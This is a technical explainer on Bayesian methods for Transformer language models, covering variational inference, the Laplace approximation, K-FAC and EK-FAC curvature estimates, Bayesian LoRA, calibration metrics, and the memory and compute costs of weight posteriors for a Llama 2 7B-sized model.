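# Variational and Laplace methods for Transformer-sized models, and what Bayesian Transformers require

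## Weight uncertainty, variational inference and the Laplace approximation

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Ordinary training picks one value for each weight, even if other values would fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian network instead averages the predictions from the different possible values, weighted by their probabilities. When those predictions disagree about a new input, the average is less confident, which gives the user some warning that the training data did not determine the answer.

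Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit David MacKay and Radford Neal with the first Bayesian treatments of neural networks, in the 1990s. Nobody can compute the exact distribution over the weights of a network of useful size, so Bayesian methods approximate it. Variational inference learns a distribution over the weights instead of a single value for each. The Laplace approximation starts from already trained weights and fits a Gaussian around them, using the curvature of the loss. Both methods are simple to state but hard to apply to Transformers, the architecture of current language models, which can have billions of weights. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark for such methods, call a distribution over all the weights of a modern language model intractable and put one on a small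 trainable add-on instead.

### The posterior and the averaged prediction

Write $w$ for all the weights of a network and $D$ for its training data, $N$ pairs of an input $x_i$ and a correct output $y_i$. For any setting of the weights the network gives each possible output a probability, $p(y \mid x, w)$. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with a prior $p(w)$, the distribution assumed over the weights before the data are seen:

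$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw .$$

The left-hand side is the posterior over weights. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct training outputs. Chang (2021) points out in *Bayesian Neural Networks* that single weights have no intuitive meaning for anyone to hold beliefs about. The usual prior is therefore a Gaussian centred on zero, which is mathematically convenient and mildly favours small weights.

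The posterior is hard to compute because its denominator, the evidence, sums likelihood times prior over every possible setting of the weights. On a grid with 100 values per weight, this sum takes 10,000 evaluations for two weights and $10^{20}$ for ten. No formula can replace it when the network is nonlinear.

The numerator is much more familiar. Its negative logarithm is

$$L(w) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \;-\; \log p(w).$$

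The sum is the ordinary cross-entropy loss of a classifier. With a Gaussian prior of variance $\gamma^2$, the last term equals $\|w\|^2 / 2\gamma^2$ plus a constant, which is weight decay. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats $e^{-L(w)}$ as an unnormalized posterior. Training with weight decay finds the peak of this posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, so only the posterior's shape remains to be estimated.

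To predict the output for a new input $x_*$, a Bayesian network averages over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x_*, D) = \int p(y \mid x_*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x_*, w_s).$$

The approximation on the right, called the model average, averages the probabilities from $S$ forward passes, each with weights drawn from the posterior. Samplawski's team uses ten draws per prediction, which takes roughly ten times the computation of a single network unless the draws can share some of it.

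If ten draws of a network's weights each give "yes" a probability of 0.5 on a yes-or-no question, the average is 0.5. If five draws give 0.95 and five give 0.05, the average is still 0.5, but the draws disagree, and more data could show which group is right. This uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge, is epistemic. Uncertainty that more data of the same kind would not remove, as with a coin flip, is aleatoric. When the draws disagree like this, an ordinary network with a single set of weights would answer 0.95 or 0.05, depending on where its training ended. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split between the two kinds is a modelling convention, and the same variability can count as either, depending on the chosen class of models and input features.

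### Variational inference

Variational inference swaps the impossible integral for an optimization. One picks a family of simple distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under $q$ of the logarithm of $q$ divided by the target. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Putting Bayes' rule into the definition gives

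$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(D\mid w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big]}_{F(q)} + \log p(D).$$

The evidence still appears, but it does not depend on $q$, so minimizing $F(q)$ alone is enough. Because the left side cannot be negative, $-F(q)$ never exceeds $\log p(D)$, which is why much of the literature describes this as maximizing the "evidence lower bound", or ELBO.

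$F$ is the sum of the expected loss, which is the training loss averaged over weights drawn from $q$, and the divergence of $q$ from the prior. Minimizing the expected loss alone would shrink $q$ to a point at the best-fitting weights, and minimizing the divergence alone would make $q$ equal to the prior. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) multiplies the expected *average* loss by $\lambda$ before adding the divergence, which gives $F$ when $\lambda = N$. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces the influence of the data and widens $q$.

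The commonest family is the mean-field Gaussian, in which every weight has its own mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ and is independent of all the others. Independence rules out any record of weights that must move together, and researchers hold this partly responsible for poor results in practice. In return the divergence from a Gaussian prior of variance $\gamma^2$ becomes a plain sum over weights:

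$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,p\big] = \sum_j \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_j^2 + \mu_j^2}{\gamma^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_j^2}{\gamma^2}\right].$$

The expected loss has no closed-form formula, so it must be estimated from random draws. Training requires gradients, but a draw from $q$ is not obviously differentiable with respect to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) solves this with a method called Bayes by Backprop. The method separately draws a standard normal number $\epsilon_j$ for each weight and sets $w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$. Once $\epsilon$ is fixed, $w$ is a differentiable function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. To keep $\sigma$ positive, the method stores an unconstrained number $\rho$ and sets $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$.

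1. Draw $\epsilon$ and compute $w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$.
2. Evaluate $f = \log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w)$, a one-draw estimate of $F$.
3. Backpropagate to get $g = \partial f / \partial w$, the same kind of gradient that ordinary training uses.
4. Move $\mu$ against $g + \partial f/\partial \mu$, and move $\rho$ against $g\,\epsilon/(1 + e^{-\rho}) + \partial f/\partial \rho$.

The method learns how uncertain to be from the product $g\,\epsilon$ in the last step. If the noise pushes a weight upward and the loss there also slopes upward, $g\,\epsilon$ is positive and the update reduces $\sigma$. For the data part of the gradient, the average of $g\,\epsilon$ over many draws equals $\sigma$ times the average curvature of the loss. Weights for which the loss curves sharply therefore end up with narrow distributions, while weights for which it is nearly flat drift back towards the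 width of the prior. A single draw gives a noisy estimate of that average, which is a large part of why variational training is delicate.

On real data sets, each step uses only a minibatch, so the divergence has to be split across minibatches, for instance by giving each of $M$ minibatches $1/M$ of it. The scheme doubles the number of parameters and needs one forward and one backward pass per step. Blundell and colleagues also tried adjusting the prior during training, but the results got worse because the prior's few parameters adapted quickly to the poor initial weights, which weakened the pressure on the posterior to move away from them. Their method matched dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is a very small test by today's standards.

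### The Laplace approximation

Laplace's method is older, dating from the 18th century, and MacKay brought it to neural networks. It starts after training has ended. Call the trained weights $w_*$ and expand $L$ around them to second order:

$$L(w) \approx L(w_*) + (w - w_*)^\top \nabla L(w_*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w_*)^\top P\,(w - w_*), \qquad P = \nabla^2 L(w_*).$$

If training reached a minimum, the gradient $\nabla L(w_*)$ is zero and the middle term vanishes. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-L(w)}$, and the exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian:

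$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(w_*,\, P^{-1}\big), \qquad P = N\,\bar H + \tfrac{1}{\gamma^2} I .$$

Here $\bar H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the *average* training loss, and $P$ is the precision, the inverse of the covariance. The form that writes out $N$, as in *The fine print on tempered posteriors* (2023), is safer to remember because training code usually reports an average loss, while Bayes' rule uses the sum.

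Suppose the average loss has curvature 4 at a weight's trained value, there are $N = 100$ examples, and the prior has precision 1. Under the Laplace approximation, the posterior precision is $100 \times 4 + 1 = 401$, so the variance is $1/401 \approx 0.0025$ and the standard deviation is about 0.05. If training ended at 0.80, the approximation puts about 95% of the probability between 0.70 and 0.90. Forgetting to multiply the curvature by $N$ would give a precision of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.45, about nine times too large. With 10,000 examples, the correct standard deviation falls to 0.005. If the loss were completely flat in this weight, the precision would stay at the prior's value of 1 however many examples there were.

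Variational inference gives the same answer here. For a quadratic loss, the parts of $F$ that contain $\sigma$ are $\tfrac12 \cdot 400\,\sigma^2 + \tfrac12 \sigma^2 - \log\sigma$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $401\,\sigma = 1/\sigma$, so again $\sigma^2 = 1/401$. The two methods can give different answers when the loss is not quadratic. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) explains that Laplace uses the curvature at one point, while Gaussian variational inference averages the curvature over $q$. If the average loss in the example were $w^4$, the curvature at its minimum, $w = 0$, would be zero. Laplace would then return the prior's standard deviation of 1, as if the 100 examples had not been observed. The variational condition would be $1/\sigma^2 = 1 + 1200\,\sigma^2$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.17 because the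 average includes the higher curvature on either side of the minimum. However, variational inference requires training with noise from the start or retraining, whereas Laplace can be applied to a network that is already trained, such as one downloaded from the internet.

Few people use the true Hessian, however. The Gaussian exists only if $P$ is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upward in every direction. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) likewise requires a true maximum of the posterior, and training a large network rarely stops at one. In the one-weight example, an average curvature of −0.05 would give a precision of $-5 + 1 = -4$, which no distribution can have. The second derivatives of a large network also take a lot of computation.

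The standard way out comes from the chain rule. For one example, let $f$ be the vector of network outputs before they become probabilities, $J$ the matrix of derivatives of $f$ with respect to the weights, $r$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $f$, and $\Lambda$ the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to $f$. Then

$$\nabla^2 \ell = J^\top \Lambda J + \sum_c r_c\, \nabla^2 f_c .$$

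The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second. It needs only first derivatives of the network, and for a classifier $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of output probabilities. $\Lambda$ has no negative eigenvalues, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has none either, and adding the prior precision makes it invertible. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the error from dropping the second term by the size of $r$ and the smoothness of the outputs. The error is zero when the network fits the data perfectly, but language models never do, because the next word of a text can't be predicted with certainty. For the last layer's weights alone, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Hessian, because $f$ is linear in those weights and $\nabla^2 f$ is zero.

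For classifiers and for squared loss, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, which averages $g g^\top$ over labels drawn *from the model's own predictions*, where $g$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the drawn label. Many programs use the training labels instead. This gives the "empirical Fisher", a different matrix, which Kunstner and colleagues show need not contain any useful information about curvature. For example, in a regression with squared loss $\tfrac12(wx - y)^2$, the true curvature is $x^2$, but the empirical Fisher is $x^2$ times the squared error. If the typical error is 0.1, the empirical Fisher is about a hundred times too small, and a Laplace posterior built on it is about ten times too wide.

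Dropping the second term amounts to replacing the network with its linear expansion around $w_*$, so the Gaussian fits the linearized network better than the real one. Daxberger and colleagues report that the real network can predict poorly when run with weights drawn from such a posterior, and that the linearized network is often the better choice. Its outputs for an input $x_*$ have a Gaussian distribution with mean $f(x_*; w_*)$ and covariance $J P^{-1} J^\top$, so prediction doesn't require repeated draws, but it does require $J$ for each new input. The matrix $P$ still has one row and one column per weight, so in practice people shrink it further, most often with K-FAC, which stores two small matrices per layer.

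### Transformers, pretrained backbones and LoRA

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a vector of fixed width $d$. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the Llama family, which many open models follow. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block mixes information between positions and has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices determine how much each position draws on earlier ones and what it takes from them, and the output matrix recombines the results. Each matrix, taken over all attention heads, is typically about $d \times d$. The feed-forward block works on every position separately. It had two matrices and an inner width of $4d$ in the original Transformer (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017), and has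 three matrices and an inner width of $\tfrac23 \cdot 4d$ in *LLaMA* (2023), so both versions have $8d^2$ weights. The feed-forward block therefore holds about two thirds of a layer's weights, and a method that puts its posterior on the attention matrices alone covers only the remaining third.

A normalization layer rescales every vector to a standard length before each block, and the block's output is then added to the original vector. Normalization has almost no weights, but it changes the effect of noise in the other weights. Noise affects the next block if it changes a vector's direction, but not if it only lengthens the vector.

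A final matrix turns the last vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling them to sum to one. Training minimizes the negative log-probability of the actual next token, so each position is a classification problem with one class per vocabulary token. With 32,000 tokens, $\Lambda$ would have about a billion entries at each position. This is one reason the Fisher form is the practical one. It only requires drawing a token from the model's own prediction and backpropagating once.

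Hardly anyone trains such a model for a single task. The usual course is to take a pretrained backbone, a Transformer whose weights have already been trained on a large body of text, and adapt it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheap way to do so. They freeze a pretrained matrix $W_0$ and add a correction made of two thin matrices,

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{n_{\text{out}} \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times n_{\text{in}}},$$

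with a rank $r$ far below $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$. Only $A$ and $B$ receive training. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so that training begins exactly at the pretrained model. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) the rank is 8. For a matrix of $4096 \times 4096$ this means $8 \times (4096 + 4096) = 65{,}536$ trainable numbers beside 16.8 million frozen ones, a ratio of 1 to 256. After training one can add $BA$ into $W_0$ once and run the model at its original speed. Hu and colleagues cut the task-specific part of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by adapting only the query and value matrices at rank 4.

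A Bayesian version puts the prior and the posterior on the adapter $\Delta = (A, B)$ and leaves the backbone as it is:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, W_0, \Delta)\,p(\Delta \mid D)\,d\Delta .$$

$D$ is now the data for the new task, often a few thousand examples. Every draw uses the same $W_0$, so the average does not include any uncertainty about the backbone that remains after pretraining.

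### Calibration error and negative log-likelihood

Most of the evidence about these methods comes as one of two scores. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 about 80 are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the departure from this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ equal-width bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and compute

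$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big| ,$$

where acc is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf the average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at confidence 0.95, of which 85 are right, and 100 at confidence 0.65, of which 65 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05.

A useless model can have a perfect ECE. On a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, a model that always answers "yes" with probability 0.5 has an ECE of zero. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does not have this weakness. It is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer. A correct answer given probability 0.9 contributes 0.11, and one given 0.01 contributes 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the average. In expectation, only the true probabilities minimize the NLL.

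Accuracy can improve while NLL gets worse. When Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with ordinary LoRA on the small version of Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles with two options each, accuracy rose from 51% to 76% but NLL worsened from 1.66 to 2.61. Assigning probability 0.5 to each option would have given an NLL of 0.69. The tuned model was much too confident when it was wrong, which averaging over a posterior should limit. However, accuracy and NLL depend only on the final probabilities, so they can't distinguish a posterior average from a single network that produces the same probabilities but represents no epistemic uncertainty.

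## Why a posterior over every weight is said to cost too much

A posterior over rank-8 LoRA adapters covers less than a thousandth as many parameters as the model has weights. Researchers who stop there usually say that a posterior over every weight would take too much computation. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, call full Bayesian inference "computationally infeasible" at the scale of large language models. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, call fully Bayesian networks "computationally intractable" and say that computing the exact covariance of a Laplace posterior is infeasible for billions of weights.

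These phrases have a good argument behind them. Lin and colleagues explain that variational methods must do approximate inference over the entire set of weights, Laplace methods need a Hessian that takes more computation as the model grows, and ensembles of separately trained networks multiply the computation needed for every prediction. The builders of language models already use all the memory and computation their budgets allow. If a posterior doubles the memory, it has to be compared with a model twice the size, and because a larger model is a fairly dependable way to get better answers, even a small constant-factor increase needs a justification.

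The size of the factors can be calculated for Llama 2 7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. It represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers, feed-forward blocks with an inner width of 11,008, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Each layer has four attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million weights and three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 × 11,008 ≈ 45.1 million, which makes 202 million weights per layer and 6.48 billion in all 32 layers. The embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix add 131 million each, for a total of 6.74 billion. These weights take 27 gigabytes (GB) at 32 bits per number, or 13.5 GB at the 16 bits that are common when a model is in use. The sizes below assume 32 bits unless stated otherwise.

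### Storing the curvature

An exact Laplace posterior needs the whole curvature matrix, which has one row and one column per weight. For 6.74 billion weights, the matrix has about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ entries and takes 180 exabytes (180 billion gigabytes) at four bytes each. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing half of it is enough, but that still takes 90 exabytes. According to *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), computing and inverting the matrix takes on the order of $Np^2 + p^3$ operations for $N$ examples and $p$ weights. The $p^3$ term alone is about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations, which would take a computer performing $10^{18}$ operations per second nearly ten thousand years.

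The exact approach needs too much storage even if we ignore the curvature between different weight matrices. The block for a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, which take up more than a petabyte. (*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) makes the same point but gives the figure as $2.8 \times 10^{13}$, which is ten times too small.) The blocks for all 224 matrices in the 32 layers would take up about 0.9 exabytes.

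The computational objection is correct for the exact posterior but much weaker for approximations, some of which need very little computation. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging* estimates only the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of each block of the curvature matrix. For a block $H$, it draws a vector $v$ of random signs and computes $v^\top H v$, whose average over draws is the trace. Each draw takes one matrix-vector product, which automatic differentiation computes without forming the matrix, using a small multiple of the computation for a gradient. This gives one number per weight matrix, enough for a posterior that assigns every weight in the matrix the same variance.

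A diagonal approximation keeps one curvature value per weight, which takes another 27 GB, as much as the model itself. Like a mean-field posterior, it treats the weights as independent.

The Lanczos algorithm also avoids storing the matrix, by exploring it through repeated products with vectors. Fifen, Karambal and Hennig (2026), in *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra*, use it to build Laplace posteriors without assuming any structure in the curvature. After $m$ steps the algorithm has covered only $m$ directions, and the usual low-rank version gives zero variance to all the others, including those of lowest curvature, where a posterior should be widest. Fifen and colleagues estimate the missing variance and add it back. On a network of 11,878 weights, small enough to compute the exact Laplace posterior, their version came very close to it. Their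 largest test had about 673,000 weights. For a model with 6.74 billion weights, each direction is a vector of 27 GB, so storing 100 of them would take 2.7 terabytes (TB).

### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps some of the correlations between weights and needs a few times the memory of the weights. It relies on a property of the gradient. A weight matrix $W$ with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs turns an input vector $a$ into $s = Wa$. If the next token is drawn from the model's own prediction, and $g$ is the gradient of that token's log-probability with respect to $s$, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is $g a^\top$. This matrix has $MP$ entries, but the $M + P$ entries of $a$ and $g$ determine all of them.

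The Fisher block for $W$ averages the products of all pairs of these entries. In the notation of Kronecker products, where $X \otimes Y$ is the large matrix obtained by replacing each entry $X_{ij}$ with the block $X_{ij}Y$, it equals the left-hand side of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top \otimes g g^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[a a^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[g g^\top\big] = A \otimes S .$$

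K-FAC uses the right-hand side. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) calls $A$ the input-based factor and $S$ the grad-output-based factor. The method has four steps:

1. Run a sample of training text through the model and average $a a^\top$ for each weight matrix. This gives $A$, of size $M \times M$.
2. Draw tokens from the model's predictions, backpropagate, and average $g g^\top$. This gives $S$, of size $P \times P$.
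3. Take $A \otimes S$ as the curvature block of that weight matrix, and set the curvature between different weight matrices to zero.
4. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $A$ and of $S$. Every eigenvalue of $A \otimes S$ is the product of one eigenvalue from each, so the inverse follows at once. A Laplace posterior also needs the prior precision, which adds the same constant to every eigenvalue.

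The approximation would be exact if inputs and output gradients were independent, but they usually aren't. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, with input $a$ and output gradient $g$. On half of the tokens $a^2 = 3$ and $g^2 = 1$, and on the other half $a^2 = 1$ and $g^2 = 3$. The true curvature is the average of $a^2 g^2$, which is 3. K-FAC multiplies the averages of $a^2$ and $g^2$ and gets $2 \times 2 = 4$, so its posterior is too narrow.

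EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, repairs this error in part. It keeps the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which form the columns of two matrices $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, and discards the products of eigenvalues. A second pass over the data then measures the curvature along each pair of eigenvectors directly:

$$\Lambda_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_S^\top G\, Q_A\big)_{ij}^2\Big],$$

where $G$ is the gradient with respect to $W$. In the one-weight example this gives 3, the right answer. In a larger matrix the eigenvectors may still point in the wrong directions, and EK-FAC doesn't change those.

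The second pass matters more in Transformers, because they apply the same weights to every token. The gradient for a text is a sum $\sum_t g_t a_t^\top$ over positions, so the formula for one position no longer holds. *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) describes the usual approach, K-FAC-expand, which treats $N$ texts of $R$ tokens as $N \cdot R$ separate examples. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, explain that this can miss correlations between positions. If the gradients at $T$ positions were independent, the curvature of the whole text would be $T$ times that of one position, but if they were identical it would be $T^2$ times as large. They expect some directions in the weights, such as those for the general topic of a text, to have long-range correlations,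 while those for grammatical roles may be nearly independent. They therefore compute $A$ and $S$ as if positions were independent, but measure $\Lambda$ with the gradient of the whole text.

K-FAC stores $M^2 + P^2$ numbers for an $M \times P$ weight matrix. This is twice the number of weights for an attention matrix and 3.06 times for one of Llama's feed-forward matrices. Over the 32 layers it comes to 17.5 billion numbers, which is 2.7 times the number of weights in those layers and takes 70 GB. The query, key and value matrices receive the same input, as do two of the three feed-forward matrices, so storing each shared factor once reduces the total to about 64 GB.

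EK-FAC also keeps $\Lambda$, which is as large as the weight matrix, so it stores $1 + M/P + P/M$ numbers per weight. This is 3 for a square attention matrix. Bao and colleagues give 5.25 for feed-forward matrices whose inner width is four times the outer one, and Llama's narrower blocks need 4.06. The Llama total, without sharing, is 96 GB. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues also split each factor into diagonal blocks and dropped the entries outside them. Splitting a factor into eight blocks reduces its storage to an eighth and the work of its eigendecomposition to 1/64.

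Computing the factors takes about as much arithmetic as running the model. For every token, the outer products $a a^\top$ and $g g^\top$ take about 2.7 multiplications per weight in the Llama shape, in addition to the two or three for the forward and backward passes. Since $A$ and $S$ are averages, a sample of the training text is enough to estimate them.

The eigendecompositions scale less well, because their operation count grows with the cube of the width. The cubes of all the factor widths in the 32 layers add up to $1.5 \times 10^{14}$. Such algorithms typically take ten to twenty-five operations per unit of that sum, so the total is a few times $10^{15}$, about as many as training the same model on 100,000 tokens. Eigendecompositions run far below a graphics processor's top speed, so the comparison is less favorable in elapsed time, but pretraining runs use trillions of tokens. *Gauss-Newton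 Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) concludes that EK-FAC's memory grows in proportion to model size and its computation slightly faster. The measured running time was roughly proportional to model size between 0.5 billion and 14 billion weights.

EK-FAC needs to be fitted only once, however many predictions use it. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) counts this large up-front computation as a disadvantage, because a user tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data may have only a few questions. A deployed model that used a posterior for every prediction would spread the same computation over millions of uses. Grosse and colleagues fitted EK-FAC to a model with 52 billion weights, though only to its feed-forward matrices.

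Drawing weights from the finished posterior also takes a manageable amount of compute. For each weight matrix, one fills a $P \times M$ matrix with standard normal numbers, divides each entry by the square root of the posterior precision along its pair of eigenvectors, multiplies by $Q_S$ on the left and $Q_A^\top$ on the right, and adds the trained weights. For the whole Llama shape, the two multiplications take about as much compute as running the model over 13,000 tokens. That is wasteful for one short answer but becomes negligible when thousands of requests share the same draw.

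The output matrix is the only one that K-FAC itself handles poorly. It has one output per vocabulary token, so its factor $S$ is 32,000 × 32,000 and takes 4 GB. The eigendecomposition of $S$ adds about a fifth to the work for all 32 layers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, closer to current practice, $S$ would take 66 GB, nearly as much as all the model's other K-FAC factors together, and its eigendecomposition would take fourteen times the work of all the others. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (2019), which reports the first use of K-FAC on a Transformer, replaced this factor with a diagonal one for a 32,768-token vocabulary. Bao and colleagues leave the output matrix out. The embedding matrix does not have this problem, because its input is a vector with a single 1 in the position of the current token. Its factor $A$ is therefore diagonal and lists how often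 each token occurs.

### Training with random weights

Mean-field variational inference has no curvature matrix to store, but it doubles the number of parameters. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) lists this doubling among the limitations that have largely confined Bayesian networks to small problems. In the Llama shape, ordinary training with Adam, the standard optimizer, stores each weight, its gradient and two running averages, which makes four values per weight, or 108 GB. Training means and standard deviations the same way takes eight values per weight, or 216 GB. IVON, a variational optimizer, avoids the extra four by computing the variances from a running curvature estimate that replaces one of Adam's averages. In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) found that IVON used similar computational resources to AdamW, a common variant of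 Adam.

Gradient noise is harder to price. The cheapest way to train is to draw one set of weights per step and run the whole batch through it. Drawing 6.74 billion random numbers is then a tiny part of the step. But all the examples in the batch share the same draw, so if it happens to push a weight too high, it does so for every example at once. Let $v$ be the variance of one example's gradient for some weight, and $c$ the covariance between the gradients of two examples that share a draw. The variance of the average over $B$ examples is

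$$\frac{v}{B} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{B}\Big)c .$$

The first term shrinks as the batch grows, but the second approaches $c$. With $v = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, increasing the batch from 100 to 10,000 reduces the variance only from 0.208 to 0.2001, less than 4%. Noisy gradients force the optimizer to take smaller steps or more of them, so they lengthen training rather than increase memory use.

Diederik Kingma, Tim Salimans and Max Welling proposed a remedy in 2015, the local reparameterization trick. If the weights are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_{ij}$ and variances $\sigma_{ij}^2$, each output of a layer is itself Gaussian:

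$$s_i \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_j \mu_{ij} a_j,\; \sum_j \sigma_{ij}^2 a_j^2\Big).$$

The method draws a layer's outputs directly instead of its weights, so each example gets its own noise. It needs two matrix products where an ordinary layer needs one, which roughly doubles the computation in the linear layers. In a Transformer, a single draw of the weights affects every token in a text, so the noise at different positions is correlated. Drawing the outputs independently at each position ignores this correlation and amounts to using a different network for each token. The correct approach is to draw them jointly, which requires a covariance matrix over positions for every output. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a layer with 11,008 outputs, these matrices have 11 billion entries in total and take up 44 GB.

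Flipout, which Yeming Wen and colleagues introduced in 2018, fits Transformers better. It draws one random perturbation $\Delta$ of the weight matrix for the whole batch. For each example $n$ it also draws two vectors of random signs, $r_n$ and $u_n$, and computes

$$s_n = \mu a_n + r_n \circ \big(\Delta\,(u_n \circ a_n)\big),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Flipping signs doesn't change the distribution of a perturbation that is symmetric around zero, so each example still sees a valid draw, and the draws of different examples are uncorrelated. Keeping the signs fixed over all the tokens of a text preserves the single draw per text. The price is again a second matrix product.

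Large training runs can also reduce the variance without extra matrix products, because they split each batch over many copies of the model and each copy can draw its own weights. In the example above, 64 copies with 100 examples each would reduce the variance from 0.208 to about 0.003.

In practice, the overhead can exceed these factors. Lin and colleagues report that Bayes by Backprop on LoRA adapters takes about twice the trainable parameters and 4.19 times the training time of ordinary LoRA. The additional parameters are a negligible fraction of the model, so the slowdown presumably comes from the sampling and its implementation. An overhead of that size would be expensive in pretraining, where a single run can cost many millions of dollars. But the measurement covers only one implementation of one method, and IVON uses nearly the same resources as AdamW, which suggests that the overhead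 is not inherent to variational training.

### Averaging predictions

A classifier that gives one answer can run the forward passes of a model average one after another without using more memory. In text generation, memory grows with the number of draws. A language model keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in an attention cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. The keys and values depend on the weights, so each draw needs its own cache. In the Llama shape, a cache holds $2 \times 4{,}096 \times 32 = 262{,}144$ numbers per token, about half a megabyte at 16 bits, or 2.1 GB for a text of 4,096 tokens. Averaging ten draws at every token takes 21 GB of caches, more than the 13.5 GB that the weights occupy.

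The draw of weights also has to stay the same throughout a response. Yang and Zhang argue that one set of weights represents one coherent hypothesis, and that changing the weights at every token makes a chain of reasoning less consistent. They apply this to Monte Carlo dropout, an older approximation that zeroes random parts of the network at prediction time and treats each pattern of zeros, or mask, as a draw from a posterior. They estimate that keeping the masks fixed on a 7-billion-weight model takes around 14 GB per user.

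That figure depends on the assumptions that the masks cover individual weights and that each entry takes 16 bits, the format of the weights, to avoid slow decompression. At one bit per entry, the masks would take less than 1 GB. Dropout usually zeroes whole units instead of single weights, and its masks for one response would fit in less than a megabyte. A server could also draw ten sets of weights once and use them for every user. Storing them would take 135 GB at 16 bits, but this amount would not grow with the number of users.

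*Position* (2026), which argues for sampling network weights, responds to the objection that nobody will ever store several copies of a model the size of GPT-5. It points out that most researchers cannot train or store even one such model, so the limit applies equally to ordinary training, and it recommends that they sample adapters or a subset of the weights. The reply is fair about storage, since an organization that serves a large model already runs many identical copies and could load a different draw of the weights into each. But it does not help with computation, because using ten draws per token takes ten times the processing for as long as the model is in service. A larger budget makes that processing easier to afford but does not reduce it.

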